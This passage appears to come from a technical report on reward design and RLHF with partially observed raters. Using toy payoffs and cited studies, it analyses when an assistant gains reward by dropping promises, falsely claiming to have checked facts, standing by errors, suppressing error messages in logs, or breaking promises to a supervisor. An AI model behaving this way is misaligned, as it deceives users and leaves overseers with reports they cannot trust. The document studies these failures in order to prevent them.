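All of these results depend on a demanding definition of success. If a designer only wants a particular deterministic policy over the given states to be optimal, a Markov reward always exists, such as one that gives 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in complex environments rarely finds the exact optimum, so the reward must also distinguish between the imperfect policies that training finds. The same reasoning applies to assistants, since nobody expects training to produce the best possible one.

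### What a longer state repairs

The task with the two reminders needs only one more bit of state, recording whether the first answer contained a reminder. The reward at the second question can then be 1 if exactly one of the two answers contains a reminder. The spelling task needs a bit for the variety chosen at the start. A transcript already contains this information, and the product construction would too if a designer had foreseen the need for it.

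A longer state also handles risk aversion within a conversation, as with a rater for whom the fifth good answer adds less than the first. Skalse and Abate mention an exception to their theorem for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state and a designer can transform the return at will. They set it aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not carry over to another one. Transcripts form such a tree because each has only one possible predecessor, the same transcript without its last exchange. Skalse and Abate's objection has less force here, because a function that adds up the points in a finished transcript and applies a concave curve needs no knowledge of how users behave.

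A reward for single transcripts cannot express some goals about averages over many conversations. Suppose a brief reply scores 1 for ease and 0 for completeness, a detailed reply scores 0 and 1, and the designer wants the lower of the two *average* scores to be as high as possible. An assistant that is always brief or always detailed gets 0, while one that chooses between them by coin toss gets 0.5. Yet under any reward for single transcripts, the coin-tosser's expected reward is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. Skalse and Abate's theorem on multiple objectives still applies when a process's states are transcripts. For the same reason, verdicts on separate conversations cannot express the goal that an assistant vary its advice across users.

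Modal tasks remain difficult too. Suppose the assistant edits a user's files and must always leave the user able to undo changes. Whether it may delete an old version depends on whether a backup exists, which the transcript may not mention. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can reproduce a modal task in any one environment, but that no single reward does so in every environment unless the modal part makes no difference. Even with a longer record of what happened, someone would still have to work out, separately for each environment, which states allow changes to be undone.

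*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also describes a task that no reward can express, because two policies differ only in a state that never occurs and so always get the same return. For example, a designer may want an assistant that would refuse a certain dangerous request. If no user makes that request in training, judges cannot use the conversations to score that assistant above one that would comply. A longer state does not help, because it only adds more situations that never come up.

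Training has to optimise for a goal as well as express it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. Subramani and colleagues consider the very general ones, such as arbitrary functions from trajectories to numbers, generally intractable to optimise. That class includes any score for a transcript. They conclude that none of the 17 is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Several of the other formalisms can express tasks that reward machines cannot.

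### What a longer state costs

The number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with their length. If a user could send only 10 different messages and the assistant could give only 10 different replies, there would be 100 possible exchanges and 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible ten-turn conversations. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* leaves out history-based rewards partly because of this growth.

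In practice, learners compress the history into a smaller state. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that some compressed states lose nothing compared with the full history. Its standard example is the belief state, the probability distribution over the hidden facts given everything observed so far. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), finding this distribution exactly takes too much computation in practice, so deep reinforcement learning methods summarise the history in a learned vector.

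A language model also converts its transcript into vectors, which may not preserve everything the reward depends on, even if the reward is Markov over the transcript. If the model doesn't use a promise from forty messages ago, it behaves as if the promise had never been in its state. State aliasing can therefore return even when the input is complete.

### A rater with a hidden state

So far the verdict has been a function of the transcript, which leaves out the rater's internal state. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, add this state to the model as an unobserved variable. They call the result a PORMDP, a decision process with partially observed reward states, and define it as a tuple (S, A, U, O, ℙ, Hₚ, r, w, e):

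- S and A are the observed states and the actions, and ℙ gives the probability of the next observed state from the current one and the action.
- U is the set of the rater's internal states, which the assistant never observes.
- wₕ determines the probabilities of the internal state uₕ at step h. It can use the entire history up to that point, including earlier internal states.
- rₕ(sₕ, uₕ, aₕ) is the reward, which depends on the internal state as well as the observed state and the action.
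- Hₚ is the set of steps at which the rater gives feedback. With one verdict per conversation, it contains only the last step.
- eₕ turns the reward into feedback from the set O, such as a thumbs up with a certain probability.

The assistant sees the feedback but not the reward. If the rater compares two conversations, the feedback depends on the difference between their rewards. Reward machines are a special case in which U is the set of machine states. The general model is much broader because w can follow any rule for how a mood builds up.

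Kausik and colleagues' Lemma 1 rescues much of the argument for the transcript. Let τ[h] be the observed history up to and including step h, and let gₕ(τ[h]) be the probability distribution of the rater's internal state given that history. Then the expected total reward of a policy π is

V(π) = E over τ [ Σₕ E over u ∼ gₕ(τ[h]) of rₕ(sₕ, u, aₕ) ]

where the sum covers the steps in Hₚ. The inner expectation depends only on the observed history. Suppose that 30 per cent of raters are irritated by the end of a certain transcript, that irritated raters experience a reward of 0.2, and that the rest experience 0.8. For the purpose of choosing a policy, the transcript is simply worth 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62.

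The proof starts from the fact that the expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards at each step. For each step, one can group all possible conversations by their observed history. Within a group, the observed state and the action are the same, so only the internal state varies, and its distribution is g by definition. The assistant therefore doesn't need to know any particular rater's mood to find the policy with the highest expected reward.

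The lemma requires the policy to choose its actions from the observed history alone. If the assistant had some other clue to the rater's mood, its replies would be correlated with that mood, and g would change with the policy. The lemma also requires the rule w to be the same for every policy.

The model also assumes that the next observed state does not depend on the rater's internal state. A user who rates their own conversation breaks this assumption when irritation makes them write a curt reply. Averaging still works, because the curt reply becomes part of the transcript and shifts the estimate of the user's mood. But the latest message is no longer enough to predict the next one. Using the whole text as the observed state restores the assumption but makes S very large.

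The lemma also concerns rewards, but developers observe only feedback. Suppose that every rater experiences a reward of 1 after conversation X, and that the chance of a thumbs up follows the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry formula. Then 73 per cent approve. After conversation Y, half the raters experience a reward of 4 and half experience −2, so the average is still 1. Approval is 98 per cent in the first half and 12 per cent in the second, or 55 per cent overall. A reward model fitted to the thumbs would therefore give Y a score of about 0.2 instead of 1. Kausik and colleagues avoid this problem in their algorithms by assuming that the observed history determines the internal state exactly.

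### How much feedback the hidden state requires

Kausik and colleagues measure regret, the total reward lost over T conversations compared with always following the best policy. Naive history summarisation treats the history as the state and then runs a standard algorithm. The part of its regret that comes from learning how conversations unfold grows as (SA)^Ω(H), where S and A are the numbers of observed states and actions, and the exponent grows at least in proportion to the conversation length H. Their own algorithm, POR-UCRL, learns the transitions over the short observed states and the rewards over histories. Its corresponding term is p·S·√(HA), where p is the number of steps with feedback. If S, A and H are all 10 and there is feedback at only one step, this term is 100, compared with 10²⁰ possible histories. In both cases, the regret also grows with √T.

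This saving is smaller than it looks for a language model. In Kausik and colleagues' illustration, the observed state is the text so far. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a bound that is polynomial in the number of states, S, is still exponential in that length. The saving helps only if a short description of the conversation is enough to predict the user's next message. The regret bound also has a second term, for learning the reward function, which can be exponential as well.

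The assistant also cannot save effort by ignoring history. Kausik and colleagues prove this with an example that resembles a support conversation in which the assistant needs an account number. The first message does not contain the number, and each later message contains it with a probability of one half. The assistant earns 1 if it asks until the number first appears and never asks again, and 0 otherwise. With memory, it can always earn 1. Without memory, it sees only the latest message and the turn count. In a quarter of conversations, the third message lacks the number and the user has not yet given it, so the assistant should ask again. In another quarter, the third message lacks the number but the second contained it, so the assistant should not ask. An assistant without memory must treat the two cases alike, so it fails in at least a quarter of conversations, however many it learns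 from.

Their combination lock example shows how much the timing of feedback matters. The lock has H digits with A options each. The agent hears a click at a digit only if every digit so far is correct, and sometimes the click is too faint to hear. The observed state never changes, while the internal state is the sequence entered so far. With reliable clicks and feedback at every digit, an agent can find one digit at a time, so a lock with six digits and ten options takes at most 60 attempts. If the only signal comes after the last digit, the agent has to search through a million combinations. Kausik and colleagues prove that any algorithm then has regret at least on the order of √(A^H · T).

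In the version with feedback at every digit, the guarantee for an existing algorithm called GOLF isn't exponential even when the whole history is treated as the state, because GOLF builds on what it has learned about earlier digits. POR-UCRL's guarantee remains exponential there because it learns the rewards at each step separately. A long state is therefore manageable if feedback arrives along the way. One verdict per conversation corresponds to the version with a signal only at the end, though a lock is an extreme case because it gives no credit for five correct digits out of six. A rater would usually give a conversation with one poor reply some credit for its other replies.

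### When averaging over raters does not help

Verdicts can depend on earlier conversations. In a PORMDP, the rule w takes only the history of the current conversation, but a user who returns after a broken promise starts with less trust. Suppose flattery raises today's verdict by 0.1 and lowers the verdict on the user's next conversation by 0.3. Training that scores conversations separately compares a flattering reply with a plain one at the same starting level of trust, so flattery gains 0.1 every time. But if the assistant flatters the user in every conversation, each verdict after the first is 0.2 lower than it would have been without flattery. Averaging over users' levels of trust hides this effect, because those levels depend on how the assistant has behaved. A state that spans all of a user's conversations would solve the problem in principle, but H would be much larger.

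Facts outside the transcript matter when they are connected with the assistant's conduct. A rater's headache is harmless noise if it is unrelated to what the assistant does. But suppose one assistant verifies a figure before writing "I have checked this and it is correct", while another writes the same sentence without checking and is wrong one time in ten. Users who later look up the figure will give the second assistant lower verdicts on average, even though the transcripts are identical. No function of the transcript can reproduce both averages. Adding a log of the assistant's actions to the state would separate the two cases if the reward model also receives it. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to designers whose experience differs from the agent's, but the reward then depends on the designer's experience, which the agent may not share.

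Raters also differ in ways that the assistant can detect. Suppose a user states something false. For 40 per cent of users, agreement gets a reward of 1 and a correction 0.4, while for the other 60 per cent agreement gets 0 and a correction 1. If the assistant can't tell the groups apart, correcting everyone gets an average reward of 0.76 and agreeing with everyone gets 0.4, so it learns to correct. If the user's wording reveals their group, the best policy agrees with the first group and corrects the second, for an average reward of 1. Lemma 1 holds here because the wording is part of the transcript, but the policy with the highest average reward confirms a falsehood to 40 per cent of users. If the assistant instead infers the group from a stored profile that is not in the transcript, the lemma's condition on the policy also fails.

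## Theory: what is learned when assistant and rater track different things

A longer state helps only those who have it. If the assistant, the reward model and the rater work from different records of the same conversation, training can favour behaviour that no developer wanted. That behaviour can be worked out from the payoffs of the promised check. The promise machine gave a total of 0.6 for a kept promise, 0.1 for a dropped one, 0.5 for a conversation with no promise and no check, and 0.4 for an unrequested check. These numbers and the thresholds that follow from them are illustrative.

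### The assistant has lost the opening

Suppose a conversation has grown so long that its opening no longer fits into the assistant's context, the stretch of text that a language model can read at once. The user now asks for the final text. In a share q of conversations the user had obtained a promise of a check in the part that is gone, and in the rest nobody mentioned one. The assistant sees the same text either way, which is a case of state aliasing. It can report a check in all of these conversations or in none:

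always report: 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

never report: 0.1q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.4q

Always reporting and never reporting earn the same average reward at q = 1/6. The threshold is this low because leaving out a promised report lowers the reward by 0.5, while adding an unnecessary one lowers it by only 0.1. At q = 0.5, always reporting earns 0.5 and never reporting earns 0.3. An assistant with full memory would report only where it had promised to, and earn 0.55.

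The loss from forgetting is therefore only 0.05 per conversation at q = 0.5, and it peaks at 0.083 when q = 1/6. But at q = 0.5, half of the users read a report they never asked for, and a developer who looked only at average verdicts could easily miss this problem.

Aliasing can affect the opening too. If users liked an unprompted offer to check as much as a promise they had requested, the assistant could promise everyone a check, later report one to everyone, and earn 0.6 without having to remember anything.

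The loss has no upper limit in general. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows this with two hidden states that look identical to the agent. In one state, action A earns R and leads to the other state, while action B loses R and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the effects of A and B are reversed. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that can tell the states apart earns R at every step, for a discounted total of 10R. An agent without memory that always picks the same action earns R at most once and loses R at every later step, for a discounted total of −8R at best.

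In this example, choosing between A and B by coin toss at every step raises the average to 0. An agent that alternates between A and B gets at least 8R, but it has to remember which action comes next. Singh and colleagues conclude that, without memory, the best random policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, but still arbitrarily worse than a policy that sees the full state.

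Randomising does not help with the single closing reply. At q = 0.5, an assistant that reports in a random half of conversations earns 0.4, halfway between 0.5 and 0.3. It helps when the same observation recurs within a conversation and the right action changes in between. Suppose the assistant has promised a check, sees only the latest message, and receives the message "go on" five times before the conversation ends. If it reports a check with probability p each time, its expected total is

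0.7 − 0.6(1 − p)⁵ − 0.5p

Never reporting earns 0.1, and reporting every time earns 0.2 because four of the five reports are unnecessary. The best reporting probability is p ≈ 0.36, which earns about 0.46. Even then, about one user in nine gets no report, and users get 1.8 reports on average. With full memory, the assistant would report once and earn 0.6.

Finding the best memoryless policy is also hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that the problem is NP-hard, though it adds that such policies can do fairly well in many settings. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, describe methods for restoring the missing state as notoriously resource-intensive. For a single promise, a one-line note such as "check outstanding" would be enough, provided someone knew in advance that promises mattered.

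### The reward model reads only the last turn

Suppose the assistant has the whole transcript but the reward model scores only the last exchange. Developers fit the reward model to verdicts on finished conversations, half of which contain a promise. If reports and silences are equally common after both openings, the best prediction for each closing reply is its average verdict across the two openings, which is 0.5 for a reported check and 0.3 for silence.

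The numbers are the same as before, but the assistant now knows which users asked for a check. It still learns to report one to everybody, because a report scores 0.2 more after either opening. For each user who never asked, the actual rater scores it 0.1 lower. More memory would not help, since nothing the assistant remembers affects its reward.

The averages also depend on the behavior of the assistant that produced the training conversations. Suppose that assistant was perfect and reported a check exactly when it had promised one. Every conversation that ends in a report then has a verdict of 0.6, and every one that ends in silence has 0.5. The reward model scores reports 0.1 higher than silence, however rare promises are, because it attributes the benefit of the promise to the report. If one user in a hundred asked for a check, the new assistant would still report to every user and receive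 an average verdict of 0.402, compared with 0.501 for its predecessor.

Comparing two closing replies to the *same* opening removes this error. If one conversation in a hundred contains a request, raters would prefer silence in about 52 per cent of these comparisons, so the reward model would score silence higher. But it would still score the same reply higher after every opening, and the assistant would now fail to keep the rare promise.

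A reward model that reads only the last turn can also reward false statements about the past. In conversations with an honest assistant, the words "as promised" appear only where there was a promise, and closing replies that contain them and report a check have an average verdict of 0.6. The model gives such a reply the same score whether or not anyone made the promise. An assistant trained on these scores therefore has an incentive to write "as promised" in every closing reply, even when there was no promise and the phrase would confuse the user.

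### The rater forgets the promise

How well people remember earlier turns is a question for experiments. For the calculation, let m be the probability that a rater recalls a promise the assistant has dropped. If she recalls it, the end of the conversation contributes −0.1, and if not, it contributes +0.5, as though no promise were open. Together with the 0.2 for making the promise, a dropped promise earns

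0.2 − 0.1m + 0.5(1 − m) = 0.7 − 0.6m

Keeping the promise earns 0.6, so dropping it gives a higher expected reward when m is below 1/6. At m = 1/6, the 0.1 lost by including a report equals the expected penalty for leaving it out.

This assumes that the good impression made by the promise outlasts the rater's memory of it. Suppose instead that a rater who forgets the promise also forgets having been pleased. A dropped promise is then worth 0.5 − 0.4m and a kept one 0.4 + 0.2m, because a forgetful rater sees the report as an unrequested check. The threshold for dropping is still 1/6, but a dropped promise is now never worth more than the 0.5 for promising nothing, so the assistant has no reason to make promises it will not keep.

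An empty promise can increase reward only if the goodwill it creates outlasts the memory of the promise. In that case, it earns more reward than making no promise when m is below 1/3, and more than keeping the promise when m is below 1/6.

### The rater remembers but cannot verify

The assistant can also write "I have checked this and it is correct" without having checked anything. The length and effort of a real check lower its reward by 0.1. A one-line false claim avoids this reduction, so it earns 0.7 if the rater doesn't find out. Suppose it earns −0.2 if she does, which is 0.3 less than an openly dropped promise. If she finds out with probability d, the false claim earns 0.7 − 0.9d on average, which is more than the 0.6 for a real check when d is below 1/9.

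| Dropped promise recalled (m) | False claim detected (d) | Drop | False claim | Keep | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.655 | 0.6 | drop |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.6 | drop |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.655 | 0.6 | false claim |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.6 | keep |

If false claims are hard to detect, improving the rater's memory does not make the verdicts favour honesty. With d at 0.05, raising m from 0.05 to 0.9 changes the highest-reward behaviour from silently dropping the promise to lying about it. If a developer gave raters a list of every promise in a conversation but no way to check whether the assistant had kept them, the developer would see fewer dropped promises and might mistake this for progress.

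Detection has to be much better to deter a false claim if the assistant is unable to do the check, for example because it can't access the source. Before making a promise, it can promise nothing and earn 0.5, which beats a false claim when d is above 2/9. Once it has made the promise, its only alternative in this example is to drop it. If the rater remembers every promise, dropping it earns 0.1, and a false claim earns more as long as d is below 2/3. An honest admission such as "I could not open the source" would lower this threshold if raters gave it more than 0.1.

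### Standing by an error

Raters who value consistency create a similar problem. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong date and the user questions it. Admitting the error lowers the final verdict by 0.2. Standing by it has no effect on the verdict if the rater never learns the truth, but lowers it by 0.8 if she does. If she learns the truth with probability d, the expected reduction is 0.8d, so standing by the error gives a higher expected verdict when d is below 0.25.

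This threshold rises with raters' dislike of contradictions. The consistency machine for supplier advice deducted 0.3 for a reversal without new information. If admitting an error drew the same deduction, standing by it would earn more reward for any d below 0.375. A designer could avoid this by treating a discovered mistake as new information, but a human rater might still penalize the admission.

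The number of remaining turns also matters, because the same payoffs can favour admitting an error early in a conversation and standing by it near the end. If each further question from the user has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the error, three questions expose it with a probability of about 27 per cent, and admitting it at once has the higher expected reward. With only two questions to come, the probability is 19 per cent, and standing by it has the higher expected reward.

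### What looks good to the rater

The false claim and the forgotten promise are instances of a general result by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a sequence of states s has a true return G(s), but the rater sees only observations O(s). She forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which assigns a probability to each sequence s′ that might have occurred. She then compares options by their expected return under this belief, with the usual Bradley-Terry noise.

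Ordinary RLHF takes her choices as if she had seen everything. It therefore infers the following return function, up to a constant:

G_obs(s) = Σₛ′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the sequences that a policy π produces, and J(π) is the average of the true return G over the same sequences. According to Lang and colleagues' Proposition 4.1, if observations follow deterministically from the states, RLHF with unlimited comparisons ranks as optimal the policies that maximise J_obs, which credits a policy for what the rater believes happened.

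The belief does not have to be rational, so B can also describe a forgetful rater. If she believes with probability m, after seeing a dropped promise, that a promise is still open, she values the conversation at 0.7 − 0.6m, as in the calculation above.

Two errors measure the gap between appearance and reality. The overestimation error E⁺(s) is G_obs(s) − G(s) where this is positive and zero otherwise, and the underestimation error E⁻(s) is the same with the signs reversed. With bars for averages over a policy's sequences,

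J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the rater overrates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower J. It gives the rater a more accurate picture at the expense of actual value.

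They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could summarise the past week in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but spends the full hour proving how much work got done.

Under their Theorem 4.5, if RLHF picks a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of the two failures relative to a truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject. The chosen policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J, so by the formula its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be higher. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

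### A log with the errors left out

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the rater reads only a log. Installing the graphics drivers adds 1 to the reward. The assistant can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards, which adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also run the CUDA installation with a command that suppresses error messages, which subtracts a further r if the installation fails.

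If the log ends after the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. She believes with probability p_H that it hid one, so she values this log at 1 − p_H(5 + r). She values a log with a visible failure at −4, so hiding the failure gets a higher value whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, this threshold is 5/6. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and p_H is 0.5. Installing openly has a true value of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.5, while suppressing errors has a true value of 3. But a hidden failure looks like −2 to the rater, so suppressing errors has a J_obs of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.5. RLHF therefore selects suppressing errors, and the rater overestimates its value by 1.5 on average, which is deceptive inflation.

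A very suspicious rater produces the opposite failure. If the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the drivers and earn 1. With p_H at 0.9, however, the rater values the short log at −4.4. Attempting the installation openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so RLHF selects it. The assistant then fails visibly nine times out of ten to avoid the suspicion that a short log would raise, which is overjustification. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example, the policy switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where the theory predicted.

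The promised check has the same structure if the rater judges "I have checked this" by suspicion instead of sometimes finding out the truth. Suppose she disbelieves any bare claim with probability s, and disbelief lowers the score by 0.9. An honest claim then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.9s, and a false one 0.7 − 0.9s. Suspicion lowers both equally, so the false claim stays 0.1 ahead however suspicious she becomes, whereas detection lowers only the false claim's score.

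Suppose the assistant can also attach several pages of working, which convince the rater but lower the value by another 0.15, to 0.45. At s = 0.2, the bare false claim looks best, with an apparent value of 0.52. At s = 0.3, its apparent value falls to 0.43, so attaching the pages of working looks best. The truly best behaviour, a real check with a short report, looks worst in both cases.

### How far the result reaches

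Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it, a case they call unrealistic. Such a rater could give correct feedback without observing anything. Deceptive inflation thus depends on the rater having beliefs that don't match the policy, which can happen when raters form their expectations of an assistant before training changes it.

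The model also differs from a conversation in several ways. Its policy sees the full state, so the model does not cover an assistant that no longer has access to the start of the conversation. Its rater has no mood or trust of her own. Her observations depend on the environment's state and not directly on the assistant's actions, which leaves out an assistant that simply *tells* the user how things went, for example by falsely saying "I have checked this". The result can still apply if the state includes the text of the conversation, but then the assistant writes much of the rater's evidence.

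### Modelling the rater's beliefs

As a remedy, Lang and colleagues explore including the rater's belief B when inferring the return function. If the rater approves of a conversation because she thinks a check took place, her approval should count in favour of checking, not of claiming to have checked.

Even with a perfect model of B, several return functions may fit all the feedback equally well. Suppose a rater values a report at 0.6 if the check took place and −0.3 if it did not, and she believes reports 80 per cent of the time. Her average valuation is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.42. A rater who valued true reports at 0.3 and false ones at 0.9 would have the same average, 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. If all conversations gave the rater the same degree of belief, no amount of this feedback would show whether she likes or dislikes false reports.

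Lang and colleagues call this remainder the ambiguity, and their Theorem 5.2 describes it as ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. The set ker **B** contains every change to the return function that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever she observes. The set im **Γ** contains the return functions that are sums of rewards for single states. If the two sets share only the zero function, the feedback determines the return function up to a constant.

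They tested the idea on four versions of their installation examples with a simulated rater. Standard RLHF never found the optimal policy, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three cases. In one of these, the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain, and they attributed the success to luck. In the fourth case, the assistant kept hiding errors. They also show that some return functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than maximising J_obs.

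A more practical obstacle is that nobody knows B. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred return. But people's beliefs differ, and in a complex environment nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about a limited number of features. For the promised check, the features might be "the promise is still open" and "the check took place". The true return is the sum of the features actually present, each weighted by how much the rater values it, and her feedback is the same sum over the features she believes are present. The theory does not assume that the return splits into rewards for single steps, so it also covers verdicts that depend on the whole conversation.

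In this version, the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across her observations. In the 0.42 example, it would be enough to show her some conversations with a log that proves the check took place. Her feedback on these would give the value 0.6 for a true report, and the equation 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2x = 0.42 would then give x = −0.3 for a false one. The method fails if raters believe every report, because x then drops out of the equation. Lang and Forré also conclude, more generally, that raters must sometimes believe a bad feature is present, or we cannot learn from their feedback how bad it is.

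They also prove that developers do not need the rater's exact features. Developers can use a richer model instead if it can represent her values and beliefs and has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model. Developers would fit a reward to the model's internal representation of *what the rater saw*, then apply the same reward to its representation of everything that happened.

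In the promised-check example, the reward model would take only the chat as input when learning from verdicts, but both the chat and the assistant's action log when scoring new conversations. If training included the logs, it would pair good verdicts with logs that show no check, and the model would learn that skipping the check does no harm.

This works, at best, only when the rater lacks information. If she has the information but misunderstands it, the pretrained model would have to imitate her misunderstanding. Lang and Forré propose prompting the model to read like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments on it.

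### Beliefs about what comes next

A rater can be wrong about the future as well as the past. Suppose she judges the promise when the assistant makes it, and assigns probability k to the assistant keeping it. She then values the promise at 0.6k + 0.1(1 − k), which is more than the 0.5 she gives to no promise if k is above 0.8. A rater this trusting rewards the promise whether or not the assistant later keeps it. *RLHS* (2025) argues that misalignment under RLHF arises from significant human uncertainty about the past or the future, and proposes simulating hindsight as a remedy.

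*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies what raters believe about the agent's abilities. In its main illustration, a rater prefers the faster of two paths because she assumes the trained agent will follow it perfectly. If the agent would actually make costly mistakes on that path, she should have preferred the slower one. In an experiment, priming people to change their beliefs about an agent's capabilities led to a statistically significant change in their preferences. The value of k may therefore depend partly on how developers describe the assistant to their raters.

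### What is optimal and what training finds

These thresholds determine which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not find it. Proposition 4.1 assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the maximum. In practice, an assistant that never tries a false claim gets no reward for one, and a small advantage is hard to detect in noisy verdicts. When d is 0.05, a false claim earns 0.055 more than a real check. If verdicts for both had a standard deviation of 0.5, it would take more than 600 conversations of each kind for a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference to exclude zero.

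Training can also produce bad behaviour that the reward does not favour. Singh and colleagues analyse TD(0), which estimates the value of each step from the reward received and the estimated value of the next step. They show that it assigns the same value to two observations if both lead to states that look alike, even if only one of these states leads to a later reward.

In the promised-check example, suppose an assistant never reports checks, makes a promise in half of its conversations, and cannot tell the two halves apart after the opening. The end is worth −0.1 after a promise and 0.5 otherwise, so TD(0) learns an average value of 0.2 for the middle of every conversation. It values the opening with a promise at 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and the opening without one at 0.2, but the true totals are 0.1 and 0.5. TD(0) therefore ranks the opening with a promise higher, although the reward penalises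 promises that the assistant does not keep. Averaging the totals of whole conversations would rank the two openings correctly.

### Deception without intent

An assistant can learn to make false reports without intending to deceive anyone. Lang and colleagues base their term on a definition of deception as regularly causing people to believe false things, where this serves an outcome other than the truth. In their formal version, that outcome is a higher J_obs, and the policy does not need to represent the rater or her beliefs. If claims of completed checks get good scores, training makes such claims more frequent, which is enough to meet the definition.

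Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests the separate question of whether a model acts on beliefs about its evaluator. They fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the model's automated grader rewards completing the task while the developer's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Any difference in the two copies' behavior must then come from their beliefs about the grader and the leadership.

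In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

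This is evidence that the late version's promise-keeping depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. The evidence comes from coding tasks with an automated grader, so it does not show how assistants treat human raters in conversation. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether such a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because their measure gives the same result in both cases.

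## Studies of how people rate whole conversations

Real raters may judge a conversation quite differently from how payoffs are assigned in the promised-check example. Their overall score could be close to the average of their opinions of each reply, or it could depend mainly on the opening, the ending, the best or worst moment, or whether the conversation was getting better or worse. To find out, researchers usually collect scores for both single replies and whole conversations and look at how the two are related.

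### Scoring replies and scoring conversations

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five rating methods. Paid crowdworkers chatted with versions of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot far weaker than the assistants of 2026. Each worker played a character, opened with "Hi!" and took six turns, as did the chatbot. The methods were:

- **One model, each reply.** The worker marks every reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, or not.
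- **One model, whole conversation.** The same worker then scores the conversation from 1 to 5.
- **Two models, each reply.** After every message, the worker sees one reply from each of two models and picks the better one, which becomes part of the conversation.
- **Two models, whole conversation.** A worker who took no part reads two finished conversations and chooses between the two chatbots.
- **Two models, self-chat.** This works in the same way, but in each conversation a model talks to itself.

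The researchers compared the full BlenderBot, which has 2.7 billion parameters, with three other models. One was the same model without its minimum reply length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one was trained on Reddit posts but not fine-tuned on dialogue. The table shows how often raters preferred the full BlenderBot, excluding self-chat.

| Full BlenderBot against | Two models, each reply | Two models, whole conversation | One model, each reply | One model, whole conversation |
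|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

The last row has the largest gap, with 93 per cent when workers chose between replies and 70 per cent when they chose between conversations. But the 93 per cent is the share of conversations in which the model won most of the five turns after the first reply. A plain average over those turns gives 82 per cent, or 80 per cent with the first reply included. Majority voting exaggerates any steady lead. A model with an independent 82 per cent chance of winning each turn would win most of the five turns in about 96 per cent of conversations.

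The remaining gap, roughly 80 against 70 per cent, has several possible causes. The workers who chose between replies were in the middle of the conversation, and Smith and colleagues suggest that nonsense is more obvious to someone who has just asked a question than to someone reading the exchange later. The two methods also produced different conversations. When workers picked every reply, each model continued from the winning replies, so a model that tends to contradict itself had fewer earlier statements of its own to contradict. We therefore can't use these results to separate the effect of how people combine replies into a verdict from these other causes.

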